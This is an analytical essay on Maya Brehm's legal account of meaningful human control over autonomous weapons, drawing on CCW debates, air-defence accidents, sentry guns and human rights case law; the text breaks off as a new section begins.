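# Maya Brehm on Meaningful Human Control over Weapons

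## The standard to judge by, and Brehm's part in shaping it

Maya Brehm is a weapons-law specialist who has written and spoken about "meaningful human control", a standard requiring that people have real, not just nominal, control over each individual attack by weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. In 2014 she worked for Article 36, the British organisation that had begun promoting the phrase a year earlier. By April 2015 she was at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, where she published *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a legal study of autonomous weapons. *Maya Brehm*, an undated staff profile from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists her as a legal adviser who now works on landmines, cluster munitions and other conventional weapons.

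An autonomous weapon system, once activated, detects, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It fires when its software matches sensor data to a stored description of a target. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike, and may not even know them (ICRC, 2021). The ICRC (2026) reported in March that armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often with a person supervising, but that these limits are loosening.

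Two bodies of law apply to their use. International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs the conduct of hostilities, meaning the fighting between the parties to a war. Its targeting rules apply to each "attack", meaning an act of violence against the adversary. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians (the rule of distinction) and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). International human rights law protects everyone's life and dignity in peacetime and, alongside humanitarian law, in war. It governs law enforcement, which includes policing, border control and any other use of state power over people outside the fighting. States may use lethal force in law enforcement only as a last resort.

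States have mostly debated autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. They held informal expert meetings in Geneva in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still calling for new binding rules.

### How Article 36 put the phrase into the debate

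People had talked about "human control" of weapons for years before anyone added "meaningful". In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with the full phrase and cited a paper from April 2013.

That paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), was a reply to the British government. A defence minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" so long as someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. The promise and the doctrine note are compatible if "control" is defined loosely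 enough. Article 36 pointed out that a human will always set some parameters of the mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. It also wanted operators and planners to have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target and the likely effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and people who are accountable for the outcome.

In November 2013 Article 36 put the argument to CCW delegates in Geneva in a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. It said the key question was "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" Article 36 doubted that any state would defend a weapon that roamed freely and killed without reporting to anyone. But it also warned that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control, since that person might press a fire button each time a light came on without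 knowing anything else.

The memorandum's main example was a weapon already in service, the sensor-fused munition, such as the German SMArt 155. A commander chooses an area shortly before launch. The munition then searches that area and strikes the first object that its software matches to its target parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 wanted states to explain how they kept control over weapons like this one before they offered assurances about future ones.

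Three years later Heather Roff, an academic, and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, reduced the case to two premises. First, people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Second, a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes (2016) acknowledged in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the word "meaningful" served mainly to signal that the concept still needed a collective definition.

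Hardly anyone disputes either premise, which helps to explain why the phrase spread so fast. This agreement also means that the premises settle few real cases. Nearly all the arrangements an armed force would actually propose fall between a machine under no human control and a person who mindlessly presses a button, such as an officer who sets the search area and then waits, or a supervisor with a few seconds to veto a shot.

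What is being controlled matters as much as whether the control is "meaningful". UNIDIR noticed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over the weapon system and others meant control over some of its functions. Control over a weapon system doesn't ensure control over each attack. An armed force may have tested a weapon thoroughly and trained its crews well, and still launch a particular attack that nobody knew enough about. In its April 2013 paper, Article 36 allowed that one attack could include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require fresh thought about the target, the context and the effects.

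### What Brehm contributed

The two papers of 2013 came out under Article 36's name, and UNIDIR credited the organisation, not Brehm, with the phrase. Her documented part begins on 14 May 2014, during the first CCW expert meeting, when she set out the approach at a lunchtime side event on technical matters. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* misprints the date as "May 2015" in the subheading to its account of that week. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, dates the meeting to 13–16 May 2014 in her *Report on Activities* (2014).

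The approach had a diplomatic purpose as well as a moral one. Only a few states might ever build advanced autonomous weapons, but Article 36 said the question of actual human deliberation and control is relevant for all states. That same month, Brehm and Moyes took part in an expert meeting that UNIDIR convened on meaningful human control. UNIDIR concluded that the concept offered "an approach to discussing" autonomous weapons but did not solve the technical, legal or moral questions. The institute took sole responsibility for these conclusions, so they are not necessarily Brehm's.

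A year later Brehm was on the official programme. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists her, for the Geneva Academy, among the invited speakers on 14 April, with meaningful human control as her subject. The response in that session was mostly sceptical. According to Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, France found the notion "too vague", India said its doubts had deepened, and Pakistan, which wanted these weapons banned, said it was "equally confused". Switzerland called it an ethical issue, not a legal one. Poland was more receptive and asked about using it as a starting point for national strategies. The next day the United States said it was more useful to talk about human judgment.

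Article 36 answered on 15 April. Its remarks, collected in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), described meaningful human control as a way of structuring debate and "certainly" not as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. It argued that nobody should develop or use a weapon unless someone can demonstrate such control over it, which it expected to be very difficult for fully autonomous systems. It added that whether a state found the concept useful probably depended on whether that state wanted to build fully autonomous weapons.

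That remark gives sceptical governments some grounds for suspicion. Wareham wrote that for the Campaign, which Article 36 had helped to found, a duty of meaningful control and a ban on fully autonomous weapons had the same result. If so, an assessor would have little to assess, because meaningful control can serve as a test only if some uses of these weapons might pass it.

### Brehm's legal reading

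In her 2017 study, Brehm treats meaningful human control as a test. She placed herself among the commentators who see autonomous weapons as part of a broader trend of automated killing and who tend to regard a preventive ban as a way of steering technology. Still, she found some room for lawful use in the conduct of hostilities, and she described the standard in terms lawyers can use. From a legal perspective, she wrote, meaningful human control "would seem to entail" that the people involved have the opportunity and capacity to assess compliance with the applicable law and to take every step the law requires of them to prevent and remedy violations.

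A person can have either opportunity or capacity without the other. An operator who fires whenever a light comes on has the opportunity to hold fire but lacks the capacity, because they have no information with which to judge. A commander who understands a weapon perfectly but cannot reach it after launch has the capacity but no opportunity to respond if a bus pulls into the target area.

This standard is considerably more useful than the phrase "meaningful human control" alone, because one can ask whether the people involved could do what the law requires of them instead of whether their control feels meaningful. But disputes about what the law requires become disputes about how to apply the standard, and no one can apply it until someone has settled which law is relevant.

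### Why only people can apply the law

Brehm's definition is about people because she thinks only people can do the assessing. She observes that legal obligations bind human beings. The US Defense Department agrees in its *Law of War Manual*, which she cites, that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and that an inanimate object could not assume one. She further claims that an autonomous weapon makes algorithmic calculations, not legal judgements. In her view, it is an artefact without intentions, so it can neither hold rights nor answer for harm.

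Proportionality shows the difference between calculating and judging. A computer can work out the path of an artillery shell because the rules fix the right answer in advance, but no formula fixes how many civilian deaths are "excessive" relative to the capture of a bridge. Brehm draws on the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who distinguish rules of this kind from standards, which do not predict the right outcome in any given situation. In her account, applying a standard means interpreting an indeterminate norm in light of particular facts, in a way that other people can accept. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) extends the point to persons, arguing that detecting a firearm is not enough to place whoever is handling it in a legal category such as "direct participation in hostilities".

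This argument concerns what kind of act applying the law is, so better software does not answer it. Brehm criticised two Dutch advisory bodies on this ground for predicting in October 2015 that autonomous weapons would be unable to apply humanitarian law independently "for at least the next 10 years". She objected that setting a timeframe assumes a sufficiently complex calculation could amount to applying the law. Those ten years have now passed, but that does not affect whether her objection is right.

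Article 36 had taken much the same position while Brehm worked there. Its director, Nash (2014), insisted in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that "it must always be a human" who makes legal determinations about attacks.

Brehm quotes the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who takes a different view. In a 2007 technical report, Arkin wrote that he was convinced robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". His claim is about conduct, so it could be true even if Brehm is right about law. A robot might kill fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier without making any judgement. Brehm also cites philosophers who reply that a machine's choices would remain morally deficient even if they always had the same results as good human choices, because the machine could not make them for the right reasons. That reply will not persuade everyone,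 because the results matter a great deal to people such as a family living beside the target.

Brehm's argument shows that commanders cannot hand their legal duties to a weapon, but it leaves open whether they may rely on one that performs well. At the 2015 meeting, Israel accepted Brehm's premise and still urged states to keep an open mind about such weapons. Wareham records its delegation saying that the weapons would not exercise judgment themselves and would operate as humans had designed and programmed them. Israel argued that people would apply their judgment throughout development, testing, approval and the decision to deploy.

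The two positions differ on when the judgement must be made. Proportionality depends on who is near the target at the moment of the attack, and a programmer cannot know that months beforehand. If the law requires a judgement on the circumstances of each attack, as Article 36 and Brehm both hold, then careful design helps the person who must make that judgement but cannot replace that person.

### What remained open

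Brehm wrote that what human control involves, concretely, "remains to be clarified". In her view, control need not be absolute, since people already accept weapons that produce effects on their own within set bounds, but states can change their minds about where those bounds should lie. She gave the example of landmines. In 1996 states agreed on rules for recording, fencing and clearing minefields, but in 1997 a number of them decided that such rules could not adequately control the harm from anti-personnel mines, and banned those mines outright. In the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), an announcement of her study, she called for an explicit legal duty to exercise meaningful human control and thought the CCW's new expert group was well placed to formulate it.

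Someone who has to judge a particular use of an autonomous weapon cannot wait for that, but can work from Brehm's reading by asking three questions in order. Can the users foresee what the weapon will do, and limit when, where and against what it does it? Which law governs the force it applies? How closely must people stay involved while it operates? The order matters because users who cannot foresee whom the weapon will fire on may be unable to say whether they are fighting an enemy or policing a border, and that determines how closely the law requires them to be involved.

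## Checking what users can foresee, understand and limit

The user of an autonomous weapon gives up the choice of each target and of when and where to strike it. Brehm points out that the user also loses some of the ability to predict the targets, times and places of strikes, and the surroundings they will affect. This is a legal problem as well as a moral one, because humanitarian law requires that users be able to foresee a weapon's harmful effects and control them in space and time.

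All weapons leave some uncertainty. A mortar crew cannot predict exactly where a round will land, but it knows roughly how far the round may stray from the aiming point. An autonomous weapon can strike the wrong object anywhere in its search area.

### Why the behaviour is hard to predict

Designers build the software around a model of the place where the weapon will operate. The weapon may behave unpredictably if that place changes in a way they did not foresee, or if someone uses the weapon elsewhere. A weapon tuned to pick out warm engines against cold ground at night might behave quite differently at noon, when rocks and tin roofs are warm too. More detailed programming helps only up to a point. Brehm cites Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, who study how people interact with machines and argue that every plan relies on skills and on-the-spot responses that it can never fully specify.

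Swarms add to the difficulty, because the group's behaviour emerges from how its members react to one another and to their surroundings. In an example from Brehm's study, the user of a patrol robot can fix its route in advance, or can let a swarm of robots organise itself inside a set area. The user of the swarm knows the area's boundary but not the routes, which emerge as the robots move. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, wrote that a swarm of hundreds or thousands of craft would be "beyond the ability of humans to control directly".

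The same board expected "surprise during operations" from systems that learn, because their behaviour drifts over time from what operators expect. Learning also undermines testing, because a test result describes the software as it was on the day of the test. In a discussion paper of November 2017, Article 36 wanted states to repeat their legal review of a weapon whenever its software or sensors changed, and warned that machine learning would complicate this by making the system's analysis unstable. An assessor should find out whether the weapon continues to learn after its last test, because good test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave in the next attack.

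### What users must know before activation

Article 36 set out what control consists of in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper to comments by Richard Moyes. It proposed four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails harmlessly when it does, and works in a way that its practical users can understand.
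- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, and someone can intervene in time afterwards.
- People are accountable, including those who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information, as well as the commander.

In Moyes's paper, predictability depends partly on the technology but mainly on how the technology interacts with a specific environment. A manufacturer therefore cannot certify it once and for all. When environments are equally complex, a weapon that operates independently over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, so its user has less control. But a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land.

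The demand for information is probably the hardest to meet. The commander must know which objects will match the target parameters, including those nobody means to hit. The commander must also know what the munition does, since a heavy explosive with a wide blast endangers people nearby whom a narrow projectile would spare, and have some idea of which civilians and civilian buildings are in the area. Different people can gather this information, but Article 36 insists that it must at some point come together in an informed judgement. Suppose an engineer knows that the weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, and an intelligence officer knows that it is harvest time. If neither tells the commander, nobody has control over the weapon, even though the organisation has the information it needs.

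All four elements appear in some form in Brehm's study. She warns that autonomy reduces predictability and makes accountability harder to secure, and she requires people to recognise changed circumstances and adjust in time. She makes transparency a duty on people, who must be able to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in a particular case. This overlap is not independent confirmation, because Brehm had worked with Moyes at Article 36, cites the 2016 paper, and thanks him for comments on a draft.

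### What happened to understanding in air defence

Weapons that armed forces have used for decades provide better evidence. Many air defence systems, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, can do everything from detecting a target to firing at it once the crew has switched them to automatic mode. People on both sides of the debate tend to regard these systems as unproblematic because they work within set parameters and under supervision.

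Bode and Watts (2021) disagree in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues 28 air defence systems and studies five incidents in which such systems brought down airliners or friendly warplanes. They found that as designers gave more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a job that was minimal yet impossibly complex. Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

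In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label the crew used to follow it, and the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. Probably because of the switch, his crew told him the airliner was descending when their own system showed it climbing. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The Pentagon's investigation reported that Aegis had "performed as designed". A system can therefore be reliable in Article 36's sense and still confuse its users.

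An armed force's own decisions can reduce its crews' understanding of a weapon, as happened with the Patriot missile system. Officially, Patriots destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, although a congressional report later put their success rate in that war below 9%. Over the next twelve years, according to Bode and Watts, the US Army grew so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. In two of the system's eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision.

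Bode and Watts conclude that operators need to understand the situation around them and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. Operators also need to be able to scrutinise those decisions instead of trusting them too readily. This last condition goes further than Article 36's list of information, since a crew can have every relevant fact and still lack the time or confidence to question what the system proposes.

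These five incidents are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works. They also had other causes. The *Vincennes*, for example, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, under rules that Washington had loosened after an Iraqi attack on another American ship. But users of air defence systems already limit the targets and the area fairly tightly, and crews still lost track of what their weapons were doing. That is good evidence that limits cannot replace understanding. Bode and Watts credit Brehm, who read a draft, with the point that blaming human "error" distracts from how the technology structures the use of force. An assessor who accepts this point will ask what an ordinary, frightened crew could understand in six seconds.

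### Limits on when, where and against what

Users who cannot foresee each strike can still reduce the number of possible strikes. Brehm describes control in present practice as a set of technical and legal restrictions on why, how, when and where people use force, and on whom or what it harms, including bystanders. For example, a boundary on a digital map limits where a weapon can strike, a timer that shuts it down limits when, and a short list of vehicle signatures limits what it can target.

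Anti-personnel landmines show how limits on place and time can fall short. Nearly all of the 1996 rules on these mines, from fencing and marking to clearance after a set period, are limits of this kind. None of the rules changes what sets off a pressure mine, which is anyone or anything heavy enough. Many states judged the rules inadequate and banned the mines in 1997.

This suggests that limits on place and time help much less when the target parameters match almost anybody. An autonomous weapon may be easier to control than a mine, because its user may be able to switch it off. But Brehm notes that a weapon with moving parts, far-reaching sensors and broad parameters could endanger many more people than a mine.

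### Where one attack ends and the next begins

The targeting rules apply to each attack, so nobody can say whether users have limited an attack properly without knowing where it starts and stops. The legal definition of an attack, from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, makes this clear enough for a rifle shot but much less clear for a weapon that strikes hours after a person activates it.

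One reading of "attack" comes from the drafters' discussion of mines, in which they reportedly held that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On that view, an autonomous weapon might begin a new attack every time it selects a target, or even every time it detects one. People would have to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality each time, which Brehm says leaves "little to no room" for autonomy. She thinks so strict a view may well be justified.

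On the opposite reading, the attack starts at activation and covers everything the weapon might strike. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Brehm cites, finds it natural to think of a launch this way. The commander then judges only once, at the beginning. If the weapon has broad parameters and roams widely for a long time, that judgement has to cover an unknown number of strikes in unknown circumstances. UNIDIR has predicted that autonomous technology will allow weapons at sea to lie in wait for periods "of hitherto unimagined duration". If a month's patrol were a single attack, a lawyer could weigh a month of civilian deaths against a month of military gains without having to justify any particular death.

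Article 36 fears that the concept of an attack will be stretched in this way. If people made legal judgements only about whole operations, an operation could seem acceptable even if it contained many individual violations. The organisation also doubts that states' own weapon reviews would catch the problem, because a reviewer who asks whether a weapon permits lawful attacks relies on a concept that the weapon may be widening.

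Most commentators accept that one attack can include a series of engagements, and several states, including the United Kingdom, recorded that understanding when they ratified Additional Protocol I. Brehm argues that people must limit the duration and area of every attack so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust the operation in time. She finds some support in existing law, which requires a military objective to offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A commander can hardly say that a truck the weapon may come across next week meets this requirement. But she suspects that states may need to add explicit restrictions.

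Her formula sets no limits in minutes or kilometres, and much depends on how one interprets "appropriately" in the duty to bound an attack. But the formula does suggest a usable test. An attack is too large if the person who launches the weapon could not judge, with the information available at launch, every strike it might make before somebody next checks on it.

### Tanks in an empty desert

In a 2013 article, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, legal scholars who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, described an apparently easy case, an autonomous attack on "a tank formation in a remote area of the desert". Brehm includes them among the commentators who picture these weapons in empty, remote places, but the two sides partly agree on this case. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the weapon would need limits on area and time, since few places are always free of civilians. Brehm accepts that,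 with a restricted range and a limited period, users can arguably presume that objects with the shape and heat signature of enemy tanks are lawful targets.

So the case can pass her test, but because of the limits, not because the desert is empty of civilians. Suppose the same weapon searches the same desert for two days. Even with no civilians there, a tank crew may try to surrender, the two sides may agree a ceasefire, or the commander may no longer want the tanks destroyed. Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means interpreting context and human intentions, which a heat signature does not reveal.

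People can also wrongly believe that an area contains no civilians. One advocate of sentry systems described the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea as so heavily fortified that there are no civilians in it. Brehm points out that North Korean defectors have crossed it and that a South Korean civilian once did too.

### What a smaller search changes

The following example, which is the writer's own and uses invented numbers, shows how strongly limits on area and time can affect the risk. Suppose unexpected civilians enter a region at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour, or one per hour in every 100 square kilometres. Suppose too that they arrive independently and at the same rate everywhere. A search's exposure, in square-kilometre-hours, is its area multiplied by its duration. The expected number of arrivals, *m*, is 0.01 times the exposure, and the chance of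 at least one arrival is 1 − e^(−*m*).

| Search radius | Duration | Exposure (km² × hours) | Chance of at least one unforeseen arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 60 minutes | 78.5 | 54% |
| 5 km | 10 minutes | 13.1 | 12% |
| 1 km | 60 minutes | 3.1 | 3% |
| 1 km | 10 minutes | 0.52 | 0.5% |

The largest search has 150 times the exposure of the smallest. Most of that difference comes from the radius, because cutting the radius to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth. With these numbers, a commander who can tighten only one limit would reduce exposure more by shrinking the circle than by shortening the search.

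The calculation assumes that civilians arrive independently, but families flee together and the fighting itself causes people to move. It also leaves out people who may have been inside the circle from the start, the size of the explosion, and whether anyone is watching who could call off the strike. The rate of 0.01 is a guess, which a real commander would have to replace with an estimate based on knowledge of the area.

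The largest omission is the breadth of the target parameters, because the weapon will not necessarily treat every civilian who arrives as a target. If the parameters fit tanks so closely that they match only one civilian arrival in a thousand, the chance of at least one false match in the largest search is about 0.08%. Parameters that match any warm, moving body would match every arrival, so even the smallest search would carry a risk of 0.5%, more than six times as high. Article 36's 2017 paper said that a system with comparatively broad target profiles, its term for target parameters, might need tighter limits on area and time than one with much narrower profiles. It also wanted reviewers to ask what else, including people, might fit a profile, and what could make the matching less reliable in different places. A low rate of false matches on a test range is weak evidence of how the weapon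 would perform in a valley where the farmers drive old army trucks.

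## Deciding which law applies and how closely people must stay involved

Brehm develops her answers using sentry systems, which are sensor-equipped weapons that guard a border, a perimeter or a closed area. Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to present these systems as defensive and limited, and therefore an easy case. The systems are also sold for places where people dispute whether the guards are fighting a war or policing.

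Brehm's main example is the Super aEgis II, a gun turret made by the South Korean firm DoDaam. In her 2017 description, it could detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, and could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-aircraft missiles. The original version could fire without human intervention. This made DoDaam's customers uneasy, so by the time Brehm wrote, a human operator had to unlock the turret before it could fire. The firm's engineers regarded this as "a temporary state". Brehm found no sentry system then in use that selected and attacked targets without direct human intervention, so she analyses what would happen if an owner removed the lock.

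The turret reportedly stood in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, at three airbases in the United Arab Emirates, at a palace in Abu Dhabi, and at power plants and pipelines. The law on shooting an intruder varies across these places.

### One gun in three places

Suppose first that a country at peace installs the gun around a power plant. Human rights law governs every shot, and it allows potentially lethal force only against a grave threat to life, not merely to keep trespassers out. If war then breaks out elsewhere in the country, the rules at the plant do not change automatically. The rules on hostilities cover a weapon only if people use it to support one party to the conflict by harming another (the "belligerent nexus"). People who switched the gun on to stop thieves had no such purpose, and Brehm argues that nobody can presume one for the shots it fires later.

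The gun might instead stand on a peacetime border and kill two soldiers from the neighbouring state who walk into its range. Brehm denies that such a weapon can start an international armed conflict "on its own". She follows the legal scholar Djemila Carron, who holds that such a conflict requires a direct causal link between the violence and one state's intent to fight another. The ICRC shares this view, which excludes mistakes and unauthorised acts. If a state installed the gun for border control and nobody decided to fire on the soldiers, the link is missing and human rights law still governs the shooting.

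This claim is only about legal classification, and further fighting could still follow. Carron accepts that the state under fire may justifiably presume the attack was intentional, and Brehm sees "a real risk of escalation". Lawyers still disagree about whether mistakes can start a war in the legal sense. But one clear merit of Brehm's reading is that a government that carelessly sets up a gun and kills its neighbour's soldiers cannot then claim the wider permission to kill that comes with war.

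The soldiers' families might still struggle to find a court to hear their case. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that people bombed by NATO aircraft were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. It later treated deaths from Turkish helicopter fire near the Iranian border as within Turkey's jurisdiction, regardless of exactly where the victims had been. Brehm calls the matter uncertain, but sees a compelling argument that combining constant surveillance with an instantly available weapon amounts to control over the people in range. Customary human rights law binds all states and has nearly the same rules on lethal force, so the dispute mainly affects whether victims can use the treaty courts.

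The third place is a military base amid active hostilities. Soldiers switch the gun on to fight the enemy, so one can presume the belligerent nexus for its later shots, and the rules on hostilities apply. The gun is the same as at the power plant, but the soldiers activated it for a different purpose. Brehm adds that they must also control the gun closely enough to be using it as a means of warfare. She takes this condition from legal work on cyber operations, according to which the internet is not an attacker's weapon merely because it connects the attacker to a target.

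Even during a war, the applicable law can change over a short distance. If the same army points the same gun at the fence of its prisoner-of-war camp, it is doing law enforcement. According to an authoritative commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, "fire may not be opened automatically" on prisoners who cross an established "death line".

### When control brings back the stricter rules

According to Brehm, people need control over a sentry system to use it as a means of war, but if they also control the situation around it, the rules on hostilities may cease to apply. She argues that if the garrison could stop an enemy soldier without killing him, there is less military necessity to kill him, and at some point the law-enforcement rules apply again.

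These claims are consistent because the first kind of control is over the gun and the second is over the people in front of it. In practice, an army that has one tends to have the other. A garrison with long-range cameras, a loudspeaker, an attentive operator and a patrol nearby has good control of its gun and is also well placed to arrest a lone intruder. On Brehm's view, an army that supervises its sentry system better may therefore use it as a weapon of war less often.

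Many specialists would not accept Brehm's reading of the law on lawful targets. At a 2012 ICRC meeting, many experts held that the main test, if not the only one, was the status, function or conduct of the person under fire. Most did not regard control over the area as decisive. In their view, an enemy combatant remains a lawful target wherever he is. Brehm relies partly on ICRC guidance from 2009, which considers how far a party controls the circumstances and the area. The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky report in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that important states and commentators have largely rejected that guidance.

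This dispute has limited consequences. The experts' test removes the stricter rules only for lawful targets, and a smuggler or a lost shepherd is not one. Many specialists also recommend, as a practical matter, that soldiers in doubtful situations increase force step by step according to the threat.

One proposal is to program the weapon to always follow human rights rules. Brehm doubts that anyone can encode a whole body of law. She also points out that human rights law is not always stricter than humanitarian law, since it allows lethal force against anyone when absolutely necessary, while humanitarian law forbids direct attacks on some people in all circumstances. She concludes that the people using the weapon must be able to notice in time that the governing law has changed, and adapt.

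The United Kingdom told the CCW meeting in 2016 that humanitarian law had accommodated earlier changes in military technology and could deal with more automation. Brehm replies that lawful use of these weapons depends not only on good sensors and algorithms but also on wide agreement about which law applies and what it requires. The British position may be right about the content of the rules, but it does not help an operator who has to act while experts disagree about whether it is lawful to shoot a man who could be arrested.

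### Why fences and warning signs were not enough

Courts have already ruled in cases about mines, which kill automatically. Brehm relies mainly on two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

*Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001) concerned the border that East Germany maintained from 1961 to 1989 to stop its people leaving. Many died there, some shot by guards and others killed by mines or by "automatic-fire systems", which were mines mounted on the fence and set off by a trip-wire. In a related case before the UN Human Rights Committee, the former head of the border troops argued that the mines lay in military exclusion zones behind high fences and warning signs, that people knew of the danger, and that international law did not forbid the mines.

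The European Court rejected such arguments. It objected to the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the devices and to the guards' orders to "annihilate border violators". None of the deaths was absolutely necessary, because the border regime did not serve to protect anyone from violence, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot. The judges gave weight to the fact that the regime denied almost a whole population the right to leave, so the case is weaker authority against a border meant to keep people out. Brehm still thinks preventing illegal immigration could hardly justify an automated killing zone.

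The facts of *Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey* (2006) are closer to those of the military base. Turkish security forces had mined the ground around their station, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg after following his sheep into the minefield. The Court accepted that the mines were meant to protect the security forces and that the state had not intended to endanger him. The minefield had a fence and signs, and the villagers had been warned. The Court nevertheless found these measures "clearly insufficient", especially since the minefield lay on the village's grazing land, and held that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life.

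Brehm infers that a state whose weapon will fire on anyone who enters an area must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. She acknowledges that the Court weakened its judgment by mistakenly relying on a treaty that did not exist when the boy was hurt.

Better sensors would have spared Erkan Erol, but Brehm says that even a gun able to tell a shepherd from an attacker would be unlawful in law enforcement, because attackers have a right to life too. Lethal force must be justified against the particular person at the moment it is used. She cites cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, including that of a Cypriot border guard who crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. She concludes from these cases that the authorities must assess each case even if the person has ignored a warning, appears to be armed or wears an enemy uniform.

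Automation also weakens the usual justification for shooting. A human guard may fire to save his own life, but if a machine has replaced him, an intruder threatens nobody at the fence. Force may still be justified to protect others, such as people inside a building that the intruder is about to blow up.

### How closely people must stay involved

Brehm requires people to be continuously and actively engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. She adds "personally" in brackets, and elsewhere endorses an African human rights body's statement that state agents must stay "personally in control" of the release of force. An operator who unlocks the Super aEgis II at the start of a night shift would not meet this requirement, but one who watches a particular intruder and decides whether that person must be shot might.

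The requirement allows very little autonomy. Brehm leaves open one possible exception, described by Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings. In his example, a hostage-taker is exposed for a split second, too briefly for a police sniper to shoot, and a machine that recognises his face fires at that instant. People have already chosen the target and supervise throughout, so the machine determines only when to fire.

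Calling a weapon "non-lethal" does not lower the standard. Manufacturers advertise patrol robots that stop intruders with pepper spray, but such weapons can kill. Holding someone may also amount to detention, which normally requires a decision about that individual.

During hostilities, Brehm asks for somewhat less control. People must exercise active and constant control over every individual attack, but "constant" can mean continuous or "at least frequent, periodic". The standard is lower because humanitarian law allows targeting by category. Soldiers may attack an enemy combatant because he is a combatant, even if he threatens nobody at that moment. An engineer who worked on an earlier Korean sentry gun applied the same logic when he said of the Demilitarized Zone, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy."

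Even in war, whether soldiers may attack a person depends on the circumstances. They must not attack combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and when in doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian. Medical staff are protected, and no party may discriminate by race, sex, religion or similar criteria. DoDaam's engineers hoped to teach their system to recognise uniforms, but a system cannot tell from a uniform, any more than from a heat signature, whether someone is surrendering. In the 1970s, states rejected fixed lists of lawful targets and chose a definition that depends on the circumstances. This is why Brehm is far more willing to accept target parameters that match tanks than ones that match human bodies.

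Brehm derives the need for continuing control from the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Legal scholars disagree about what this duty involves. Schmitt and Thurnher, whose desert example she accepts within limits, imagine algorithms that measure doubt and hold fire when it exceeds a set threshold. Peter Margulies, whom she follows more closely, wants limits on area and time together with frequent checks and adjustments, but does not require a person to authorise each shot. The treaty text contains too little about procedure to settle the disagreement, so Brehm says only that the duty "arguably" calls for this degree of control.

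Brehm does not define "frequent", but the gun's range gives a rough guide. The Super aEgis II could detect someone three kilometres away by day, a distance that takes 36 minutes to walk at five kilometres an hour. Walking its night-time range would take about 26 minutes. If an operator looked at the screen once an hour, someone could walk the whole way with their hands raised without anyone seeing them. A car would need only a few minutes. Periodic checks on a gun that can fire on people would probably have to be nearly continuous to be frequent enough.

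### Explaining the decision afterwards

Brehm has three grounds for her last requirement, that people be able to explain an algorithm's targeting decisions.

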